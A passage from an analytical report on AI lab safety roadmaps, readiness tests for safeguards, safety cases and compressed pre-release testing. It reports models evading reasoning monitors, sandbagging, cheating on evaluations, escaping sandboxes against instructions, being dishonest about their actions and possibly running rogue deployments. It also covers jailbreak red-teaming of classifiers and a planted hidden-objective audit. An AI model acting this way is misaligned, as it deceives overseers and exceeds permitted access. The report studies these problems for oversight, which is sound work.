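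If Anthropic meets both January deadlines, it will have most of the list in place by early 2027, with very little margin. If either project slips by as much as Phase 1 of the secure environment did, that project will finish in mid-May.

The list omits "Leveling up", Anthropic's large effort to protect its systems against theft of model weights and tampering with training. In May, the company thought this work important enough to take resources from a moonshot. It is due in July 2027, which would be about five months too late if AI can automate research in February 2027.

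Some of the work is already under way. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. In October it added platform security and physical security for data centres to the goal, as it expands its own data centres. But the goal only requires Anthropic to complete a strong majority of the improvements on its list.

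The threshold may also have been reached early. On 10 November, about seven weeks before the two January deadlines, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met. It based this partly on what it expected from future models, so early 2027 may still be the right date for when models actually reach the threshold. Anthropic plans these measures for that threshold but does not require them to be complete when a model reaches it. Finishing them late therefore breaks no promise, but it means less protection is in place at that point than the company planned.

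Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. He thinks the planned measures are good but address misuse, theft and bad behaviour that a model already shows. He sees the main danger of automated research as capabilities growing so fast that current safety methods stop working. If he is right, Anthropic could complete every item on the list and still be unprepared.

He is largely right about the February goals, none of which dealt directly with the speed of progress. The January policy goal does, but it is a proposal to governments and can't protect anyone until they act on it.

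### Goals without a penalty

Mowshowitz calls the policy behind the roadmap "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He accepts aspirational goals alongside firm promises, but sees no firm promises in the new policy. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a personal blog, criticises the company for replacing a rule that could have stopped a release with one that only documents it. Karnofsky defends the approach by arguing that staff work harder towards ambitious but achievable goals.

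The changes to the roadmap support arguments both for and against binding goals. If the May deadline for the secure environment had been binding, Anthropic would have kept resources on an inventory and delayed security work it considered more valuable. Being able to postpone probably made the company safer. But a binding alignment goal would have made it finish testing its assessments, which seems well worth requiring.

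A consequence for missing a date could also come from outside the roadmap. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the six-week delay to the company's next model if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by January. This gives staff a stronger reason to finish on time than a roadmap date does, although the company still decides how much progress is enough.

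Anthropic also grades its own goals, and "broadly achieved" is loose enough to allow generous grading. Outside evaluators could make the grades more credible. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that evaluators embedded in the company could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

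Every full-time Anthropic employee can read the complete roadmap, so an evaluator with the same access could check Anthropic's grades against the details the public version omits.

These checks are at an early stage. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

### Plans without dates

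OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks link safeguards to capability levels instead of dates. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong, describes one arrangement in which a company draws up a response once a model reaches an alert level, then applies measures chosen in advance, and may pause if they seem insufficient.

Rules like these are clearer than Anthropic's roadmap about what a dangerous model requires, but outsiders can't use them to tell whether the work is on schedule before the model arrives. If a safeguard at OpenAI or Google DeepMind fell four and a half months behind, no date in their frameworks would reveal the delay.

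## How can a lab tell that a technique is ready?

A target date is of little use unless the lab has also decided what counts as finished. A *readiness criterion* is a test, set in advance, of whether a technique is good enough to rely on. The timing matters because a team that has spent a year on a technique, with a release waiting, has a strong incentive to conclude that it works.

### Readiness levels

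NASA grades new technology on a scale of *technology readiness levels*. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 9, the finished system has worked on a real mission. A component moves up by passing tests in increasingly realistic conditions, so managers can see which parts of a spacecraft are still at the research stage.

Lavin and Renard (2020) proposed a similar scale for machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, because they thought modern tools made it too easy to rush a model into use. The longer version by Lavin and colleagues, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), starts at level 0, for ideas that nobody has tried. To leave level 0, a team has to write down its hypotheses, its research plan and the state of its data. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) adapts the scale to autonomous spacecraft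 and adds a review by a research lead, such as a PhD supervisor, who checks whether the idea is mathematically valid and could be new or useful.

A rough scale for safety techniques might have five stages:

| Stage | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Idea | A clear hypothesis and a way to test it |
| Laboratory result | The technique works on a problem the team set up itself |
| Attacked prototype | Skilled people fail to break it when paid to try |
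| Production version | Cost, speed and false alarms are tolerable on real traffic |
| Dependable use | It keeps working on new models and against new attacks |

The comparison with spacecraft stops holding at the last stage, because the conditions a safety technique must work under change with every model. A heat shield that has survived re-entry will meet the same physics on the next flight, and engineers can retest it if the mission changes. Anthropic produces roughly one model every two months, so if a technique takes six months to qualify, there will be about three new models before the tests are finished. People also keep inventing new ways to get past filters. A readiness rating for a safety technique therefore means little unless it specifies the model and the attackers used in testing.

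### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against weapons requests are a well-documented example of a technique moving through these stages. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for them in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The filters had to withstand *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. They also had to be cheap enough to run and accurate enough for a live product, and easy to update when new threats appeared.

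The method starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the chemistry rules allow explaining high-school material but not helping someone buy restricted chemicals. A model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests writes many sample questions and answers based on the rules. The team then varies the samples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. It uses the results, along with harmless text, to train one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the model's answer.

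The output classifier can't wait for the complete answer, because users see the text as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set limit. In simplified form, training minimizes:

loss = λ × L + the sum over all t of BCE(y, pₜ)

pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens, where y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate gets further from y. L is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Because the BCE penalty applies after every token, training rewards the classifier for recognizing a harmful answer early.

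To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform for paid security testing, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A full success required answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Nobody achieved this in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as the unprotected model's.

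One report looked like a success at first. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the whole deployed system as well as the classifier.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be useful in a product, so the team built a more selective version and ran automated tests on it using jailbreaks that weren't in its training data. The system refused more than 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. With them, it also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and took 23.7% more computing power to run.

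These results come from two different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, and its successor had acceptable costs, but the paper doesn't show that any single version met both requirements.

Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, four months after the paper. Pressure from its scaling policy helped make the work a priority. The technique was only just practical enough to use. A year after the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that the 2025 system's refusals and computing overhead had limited how practical it was to deploy.

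Cunningham and colleagues had also found two kinds of attack that could get past the older design, partly because each classifier saw only one side of the conversation. The attacks made the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. This did little to reassure them, because the difference between the two suggested that somebody could find an attack that reduced accuracy less.

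Their solution was an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair, so in the next version a small classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the two together used less than half as much as running the larger one on everything. The final version replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that needs almost no extra compute because it uses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer.

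In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The costs are calculated from the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| System | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Cost, with the older pair as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 1.9 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage version | 0.9 | about 0.28 |
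| Final version with probes | Lowest of the four | under 0.04 |

The savings are large, and the final version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. The evidence that the exchange classifier was harder to break is weaker. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the older pair and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. If the failure rate hadn't changed, we would expect about four failures in the second test, and testers would still find two or fewer about one time in five.

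In more than 1,700 hours of trying, no paid tester found an attack on the final version that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. That is encouraging, but the bounty programme's testers had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, and experts outside the programme found some with much effort and automated tools. Hours of human testing are also becoming a weaker measure of readiness, since Anthropic's automated red-teaming system now matches or beats the best bounty submissions within two days.

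### Interpretability in audits

It is harder to tell when an audit for hidden aims is ready, because a clean result could mean that the model is fine or that the audit missed something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues addressed this by planting a flaw in a model and testing auditors on it. They trained the model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were mistaken.

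Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer would. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into more understandable parts, but they also searched the training data and tried to get the model to reveal the objective. The result is good evidence that auditors with full access can find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence for interpretability specifically. The test also covered only one model with one planted flaw.

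Six months later, Anthropic included interpretability tests in a new model's safety evaluations for the first time, as reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. They could not easily have learned this by observing the model's behaviour alone.

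By February 2026, interpretability had become part of Anthropic's formal argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't have undermined the company's assessment of the model's alignment. It cites seven kinds of evidence, including "exploratory interpretability investigations", the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to carry out sabotage, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.

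The word "exploratory" seems right. Interpretability evidence now accompanies every recent Anthropic model, but the company only aims to make interpretability reliable at detecting most model problems by 2027. A worrying finding can be a good reason to hold a model back, but finding no problems isn't yet strong grounds for releasing it.

A lab could turn Marks and colleagues' experiment into a readiness criterion. For example, it could plant different flaws in 20 models, mix them with 20 normal ones, and require auditors to catch at least 18 of the flawed models while wrongly flagging no more than 2 of the normal ones. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a flaw that arises naturally may be harder to find than a planted one. But the lab would know how often its audits miss known kinds of flaws, and it could repeat the test for each new generation of models.

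### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and another model can check that text for signs of trouble. This monitoring was one of the easiest safety techniques to use, and Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines depended heavily on it.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring, which covers written reasoning, actions and internal activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, the requirement covered every use of tools. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it extended monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

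On the same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to what it was doing. When OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection, the monitors sometimes missed sabotage and deliberate underperformance on tests.

There are reasons not to read too much into this. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and the company thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also behaved better overall, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

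However, a fall in flags is only reassuring if the monitor is still as good at finding misbehaviour. If a monitor catches 80% of violations by one model and 40% by the next, flags will halve even if both models misbehave equally often. Nothing OpenAI reported suggests that its monitor's detection rate fell that much in ordinary use, and Astra also did better on the company's other alignment tests. Still, a lab that uses one monitor to judge both its models and its safety progress needs to test the monitor separately, for example by planting violations that it should catch.

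OpenAI responded by monitoring more widely and calling for auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning. Wider monitoring makes sense because a weaker monitor can still catch many problems. The obvious replacement is to read the model's internal activity, but much of that work is still at an early stage. A lab has to start work on the replacement well before the existing technique fails, and OpenAI had no date for when Astra's reasoning would become less reliable.

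Labs may be able to keep reasoning monitors effective for longer. If a grader sees a model's reasoning during training and penalizes suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave those thoughts out while behaving as before. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders for this reason. But the rule also stops developers from using training to correct reasoning they can see is bad.

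### When a technique stops being adequate

All three techniques had to change, or lost some of their value, as models and attacks improved. The classifiers needed a new design within a year. Interpretability became more important as models got better at recognizing tests, and written reasoning became less informative in a model that was otherwise better.

Progress in alignment can also reverse. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment. The company presumably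 used many of the same methods on both models, so their success on the first didn't guarantee success on the second.

A readiness criterion needs rules for when to repeat the test. A lab could retest a technique on every new model, whenever someone finds a new kind of attack, and whenever the technique's detection rate drops below a set level. That is practical only if the test is quick and cheap.

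In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed common limits that would turn one such test, whether people can still monitor a model, into an industry rule. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published eight days earlier. He wanted developers to agree on which monitoring improvements they needed before each threshold.

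To decide when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, which makes it easier to forecast than a test that models suddenly start to pass. But the result depends on the text and on how each model divides it into tokens, so the companies would need a common method. Perplexity also measures general ability, and two models with the same perplexity could differ in how easy they are to monitor. The decision would therefore have to depend mostly on the monitoring test, and OpenAI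 has not proposed a pass mark for it.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* handles these problems better than a readiness level because it concerns a particular system in a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted it. Buhl and colleagues applied it to advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

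A safety case has to connect its evidence to its conclusion. For a model protected by classifiers, a simplified version might run as follows:

- Claim: releasing the model won't let people without expertise make a chemical or biological weapon.
- Argument: such people would need reliable, detailed answers to most of a long series of questions, which they could get only with a universal jailbreak.
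- Evidence: paid testers found no universal jailbreak in a stated number of hours, and the lab can find and block new ones quickly.
- Conditions: the case holds for this model, with these classifiers, until someone finds a universal jailbreak that the lab can't block.

Testers' failure to get ten answers would be weak evidence about weapons without the argument that someone building a weapon would need help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues make roughly this argument to explain why they concentrated on universal jailbreaks. The argument is weaker for someone who needs help with only one difficult step, because that person may not need a universal jailbreak.

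In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage, partly because the model had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down and to complete long software tasks. Both limits were reasonable evidence at the time, but they tend to disappear as models improve, so the argument may not hold for later models. Anthropic plans a new Risk Report every three to six months, and a premise could fail between reports unless the company checks it with each model.

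### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed documentation that would have to justify a training run before it started or continued. The documentation would have to cover alignment, monitoring and containment, which means keeping a model inside its sandbox. 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes in detail who would check the justification.

Someone outside the team that wrote the case would look for flaws in it, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent that the training team would have to answer. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI would start following its prepared plan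 for pausing every affected run.

During the run, OpenAI would also keep records of the model's activity that nobody could alter, track whether the model recognized when it was being tested, and use earlier versions of the model to attack its own sandboxes. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers would rerun parts of the training to find the cause, and the company would publish the results.

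The dissent and the vetoes are useful because they make people other than the technique's developers responsible for finding out whether it works. The automatic pause also shifts the burden of a slow response to the training team, because an unanswered alert holds up their work. But everyone with a veto is a senior employee of a company that loses money when training stops. Mowshowitz wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes too.

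He considers OpenAI's guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that the approach depends on listing risks, so a danger nobody has thought of gets no safeguard. He also wants any attempt at serious misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. That would improve the evidence on readiness considerably, because a lab that counts only successful attempts can't distinguish a model that never tries from one that tries often and fails.

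In September, OpenAI described the guidelines as best practices it was implementing internally. By November, it had introduced safety cases and was measuring how well it could monitor models during training and before deployment.

### What established safety engineering would add

Researchers in traditional safety engineering think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews the research on safety cases for advanced AI. Its main objection is that most of this research covers only the decision to deploy, when developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they haven't found anything wrong.

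In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. For AI, it would cover choices such as removing dangerous material from the training data, or rejecting a new design that performs better but hides more of its reasoning. A lab would begin by listing the hazards, estimating the risk of each and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

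Feakins and colleagues also found problems in how AI researchers build safety cases. One published example supports the claim that a model poses no new risk of cyberattack with test results alone, without explaining how the results support it. Another paper recommends *risk cases*, which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases.

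If developers skip the underlying risk assessment, they can end up with "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that safety cases for AI encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

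OpenAI's proposal, published six months after their paper, answers part of the criticism by moving the argument from release to training and requiring changes to how the company trains its models. But The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a safety case by stage, because decisions at one stage affect risks at the next. For example, a choice in training about who sees the model's reasoning partly determines whether monitors will work after release.

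The comparison with aerospace is less convincing on design, because aircraft engineers know a great deal about which design choices prevent which failures, while nobody can yet list the training decisions that reliably produce an honest model. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation, because new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability. AI labs will have to rely more on testing the finished product than aircraft makers do, at least until researchers understand training much better.

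Even so, their approach would move the start of safety work earlier. A lab can base an argument on final tests in the weeks before a release. If the case has to include decisions about training data and model design, the lab must start it before training, which could be many months sooner.

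## What do release dates do to safety work?

Much of the safety testing still happens in the few weeks before a launch, while product teams wait for the result, so testers do only what they have time for. Starting the safety case when the model is being designed would spread the work over many months.

### From checkpoint to launch

Developers start testing before a model is finished. During training they save *checkpoints*, snapshots of the model at different stages, and give some of these to testers. The work then goes roughly as follows, though many of the steps overlap:

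1. Staff run automated tests of dangerous abilities.
2. If the scores suggest that the model may have reached a threshold, experts examine it more slowly, for example by attacking it by hand.
3. Outside testers run their own evaluations, usually through a connection to the company's servers.
4. Researchers carry out an alignment assessment, which looks at how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do.
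5. Safety staff advise the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model.
6. The company publishes a system card describing the tests and the remaining risks.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, the automated tests measure the danger only indirectly. They can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so slower work follows. Before a release, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

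GPT-5 had one of the more generous schedules. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled from company documents using an AI model, checking only some of the entries. If the dates are right, OpenAI had six days to act on anything METR found.

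### Which tasks can go faster

Money speeds up some of this work. A lab can run automated tests on more computers and book human testers in advance. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system now does work in a day or two that used to take its bounty programme weeks.

Other tasks are harder to compress. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude that outside testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. These testers usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong. Some tests also have a minimum length. To learn what a model does in five days of independent work, a lab has to let the model work for five days, and running more copies in parallel doesn't shorten the test.

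Interpreting the results takes time too. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

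The biggest problem for a schedule is that a fix needs another test. Suppose testers need eight days to attack a set of safeguards, engineers need four to repair what the testers find, and the testers need eight more to check the repair. That takes 20 days even with no delays between steps. A lab with 14 days left has to delay the launch, restrict it, or release the model before testers have fully checked the repair.

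In April 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards before launching the model. In OpenAI's own red-teaming, the final version blocked every serious jailbreak for cyberattacks that testers had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test that version. The changes may have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's own account as evidence.

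Testing an earlier checkpoint saves time, but testers examine a different system from the one customers get. How much this matters probably depends on the test. Small changes late in training may have little effect on a model's knowledge of biology, but changing one setting in a filter can create or fix a vulnerability.

### Reports of compressed testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. The tests were the first big chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources.

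A member of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the timing was "squeezed" but said a week had been enough. The team had held dry runs for several weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human testers ready in different cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

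Both sides therefore agree that the testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Nobody in the article claims that the tests missed a danger, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The fallback was a good idea because it gave the company something to launch even if the results were bad. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results, and a group with so little time will find it hard to ask for another test.

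The one-week figure covers only the tests for catastrophic risks. According to miclchen's list, OpenAI's outside red-teamers worked from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch on 13 May. OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, so customers had used the model for almost three months before they could read the full account of its risks.

According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer model, because OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) puts the number of sources at eight, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the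 practice "reckless".

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had committed to retraining models on specialist data to see how dangerous someone could make them, for example in biology, but had done so only with older, less capable models. This kind of testing needs custom datasets and outside experts. A former employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final versions.

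OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair, since automated tests can do in hours some of what people once did by hand. Some testers also had more than a few days with o3. METR says it worked on o3 and a smaller model for three weeks, while OpenAI says 15 days. But automation doesn't answer the complaint about specialist retraining, because it can't make up for a test that nobody runs on the new model. Even three weeks is within the range in which Charnock and colleagues expect testers to find mainly obvious problems.

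### How long outside testers get

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. The published figures in miclchen's list mostly fall well short of that:

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, 4 weeks of access |
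| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 reaches the European figure, and only if every working day between the first checkpoint and the release counts. The table can't establish a trend, because companies often don't disclose access times and the testers do different work. A small update to a known model also takes less time to test than a new model.

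Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a short release schedule limiting safety testing. Apollo Research, one of the few outside groups that specialise in scheming, received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without that assessment.

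Companies have commercial reasons to keep these periods short. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that through June 2026 a model stayed at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. If giving outsiders four weeks instead of one delayed a launch by three weeks, that would be more than 40% of the median time in the lead. The actual delay is often shorter, because testing can overlap with other launch work. Charnock and colleagues add that longer access takes up more staff time at the company, and that the model may change so much during the 20 days that the results no longer apply to the released version.

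More days of testing would also leave some questions unanswered. METR considered the misbehaviour it found in GPT-5.6 Sol mildly reassuring, because it was obvious enough to catch. If a later model shows less misbehaviour, training may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to hide it. METR thinks testers can't tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

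### Internal use before the audit is finished

Anthropic's own staff faced a similar limit. In its February 2026 roadmap, the company warned that interpretability work on new models was "at risk of taking longer than initial release dates."

The roadmap set different rules for public and internal use. Anthropic would finish its alignment assessment before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. For a new internal deployment, the executive in charge of its scaling policy could, and usually would, allow temporary use before the audit was complete. Staff then had to finish the audit and seek approval again "within a reasonable period of time", and Anthropic would review these decisions in its Risk Reports.

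One practical reason for this rule is that some auditing requires people to use the model, and limited use by trained staff is less risky than a public launch in some respects, such as misuse by strangers. But the rule may get the order backwards for misalignment. Anthropic said the internal models it would audit included, at a minimum, those doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Such a model could tamper with the company's code from its first day of work. If the audit took three weeks, the company would then have to check three weeks of the model's work.

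The rule also put no number on a reasonable period, and Anthropic retired the goal that contained it in October.

### What releases are good for

A release date also pushes people to finish their work. Anthropic kept up its interpretability work, which goes into each model's system card, but fell short on its exercises with deliberately misaligned models, which it reports separately from releases. A single comparison proves little, and the two tasks may differ in difficulty, but this is what one would expect if launches make people finish and write up their tests.

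The second argument is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and in limited internal use it behaved in ways that no existing test had covered. Earlier models stopped when a security control blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once got out of its sandbox and posted results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only inside the company. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that judged actions one at a time.

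OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

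This is good evidence that a lab learns things from use that it doesn't learn from its tests. The replay was small and couldn't recreate the original situations exactly, but the new failures were real and the company wouldn't have known to test for them. However, all of this happened before any public release, so the example supports giving a few monitored users access first and slowly adding more, which a lab can do without a launch date.

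This case also shows the risk of learning from use. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already copied the method. The copying was harmless because the method just trained a small language model faster. But a company also can't take back stolen weights or an attack on someone else's network. Learning from use works when the first failure is small and someone notices it in time.

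Testing a model before release can itself do harm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face breach were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude models also escaped test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off and entered outside organizations' systems. In both cases, the company needed working containment before it began the kind of test that usually precedes a release. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

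### Reviews that don't wait for a release

METR had drawn a similar conclusion in its report on GPT-5 a year earlier. Because some of the main dangers can arise before release, it also assessed whether developing the model a little further would be risky. METR thought developers should ideally make this assessment themselves, before or during training.

METR (2025) then announced that it would periodically assess each company as a whole instead of a single model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small *rogue deployments*, groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It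 didn't think the agents could have made these deployments hard to shut down. It would have been difficult to assess these risks by testing one finished product, because they depend on the company's monitoring and security as well as on the model.

The exercise had serious limits. Any company could leave without METR disclosing it, and METR mostly didn't contest redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central, partly to protect its working relationships. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had office space and internal access at Anthropic since October, and that METR can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. These terms are much better, but Anthropic still grants them voluntarily.

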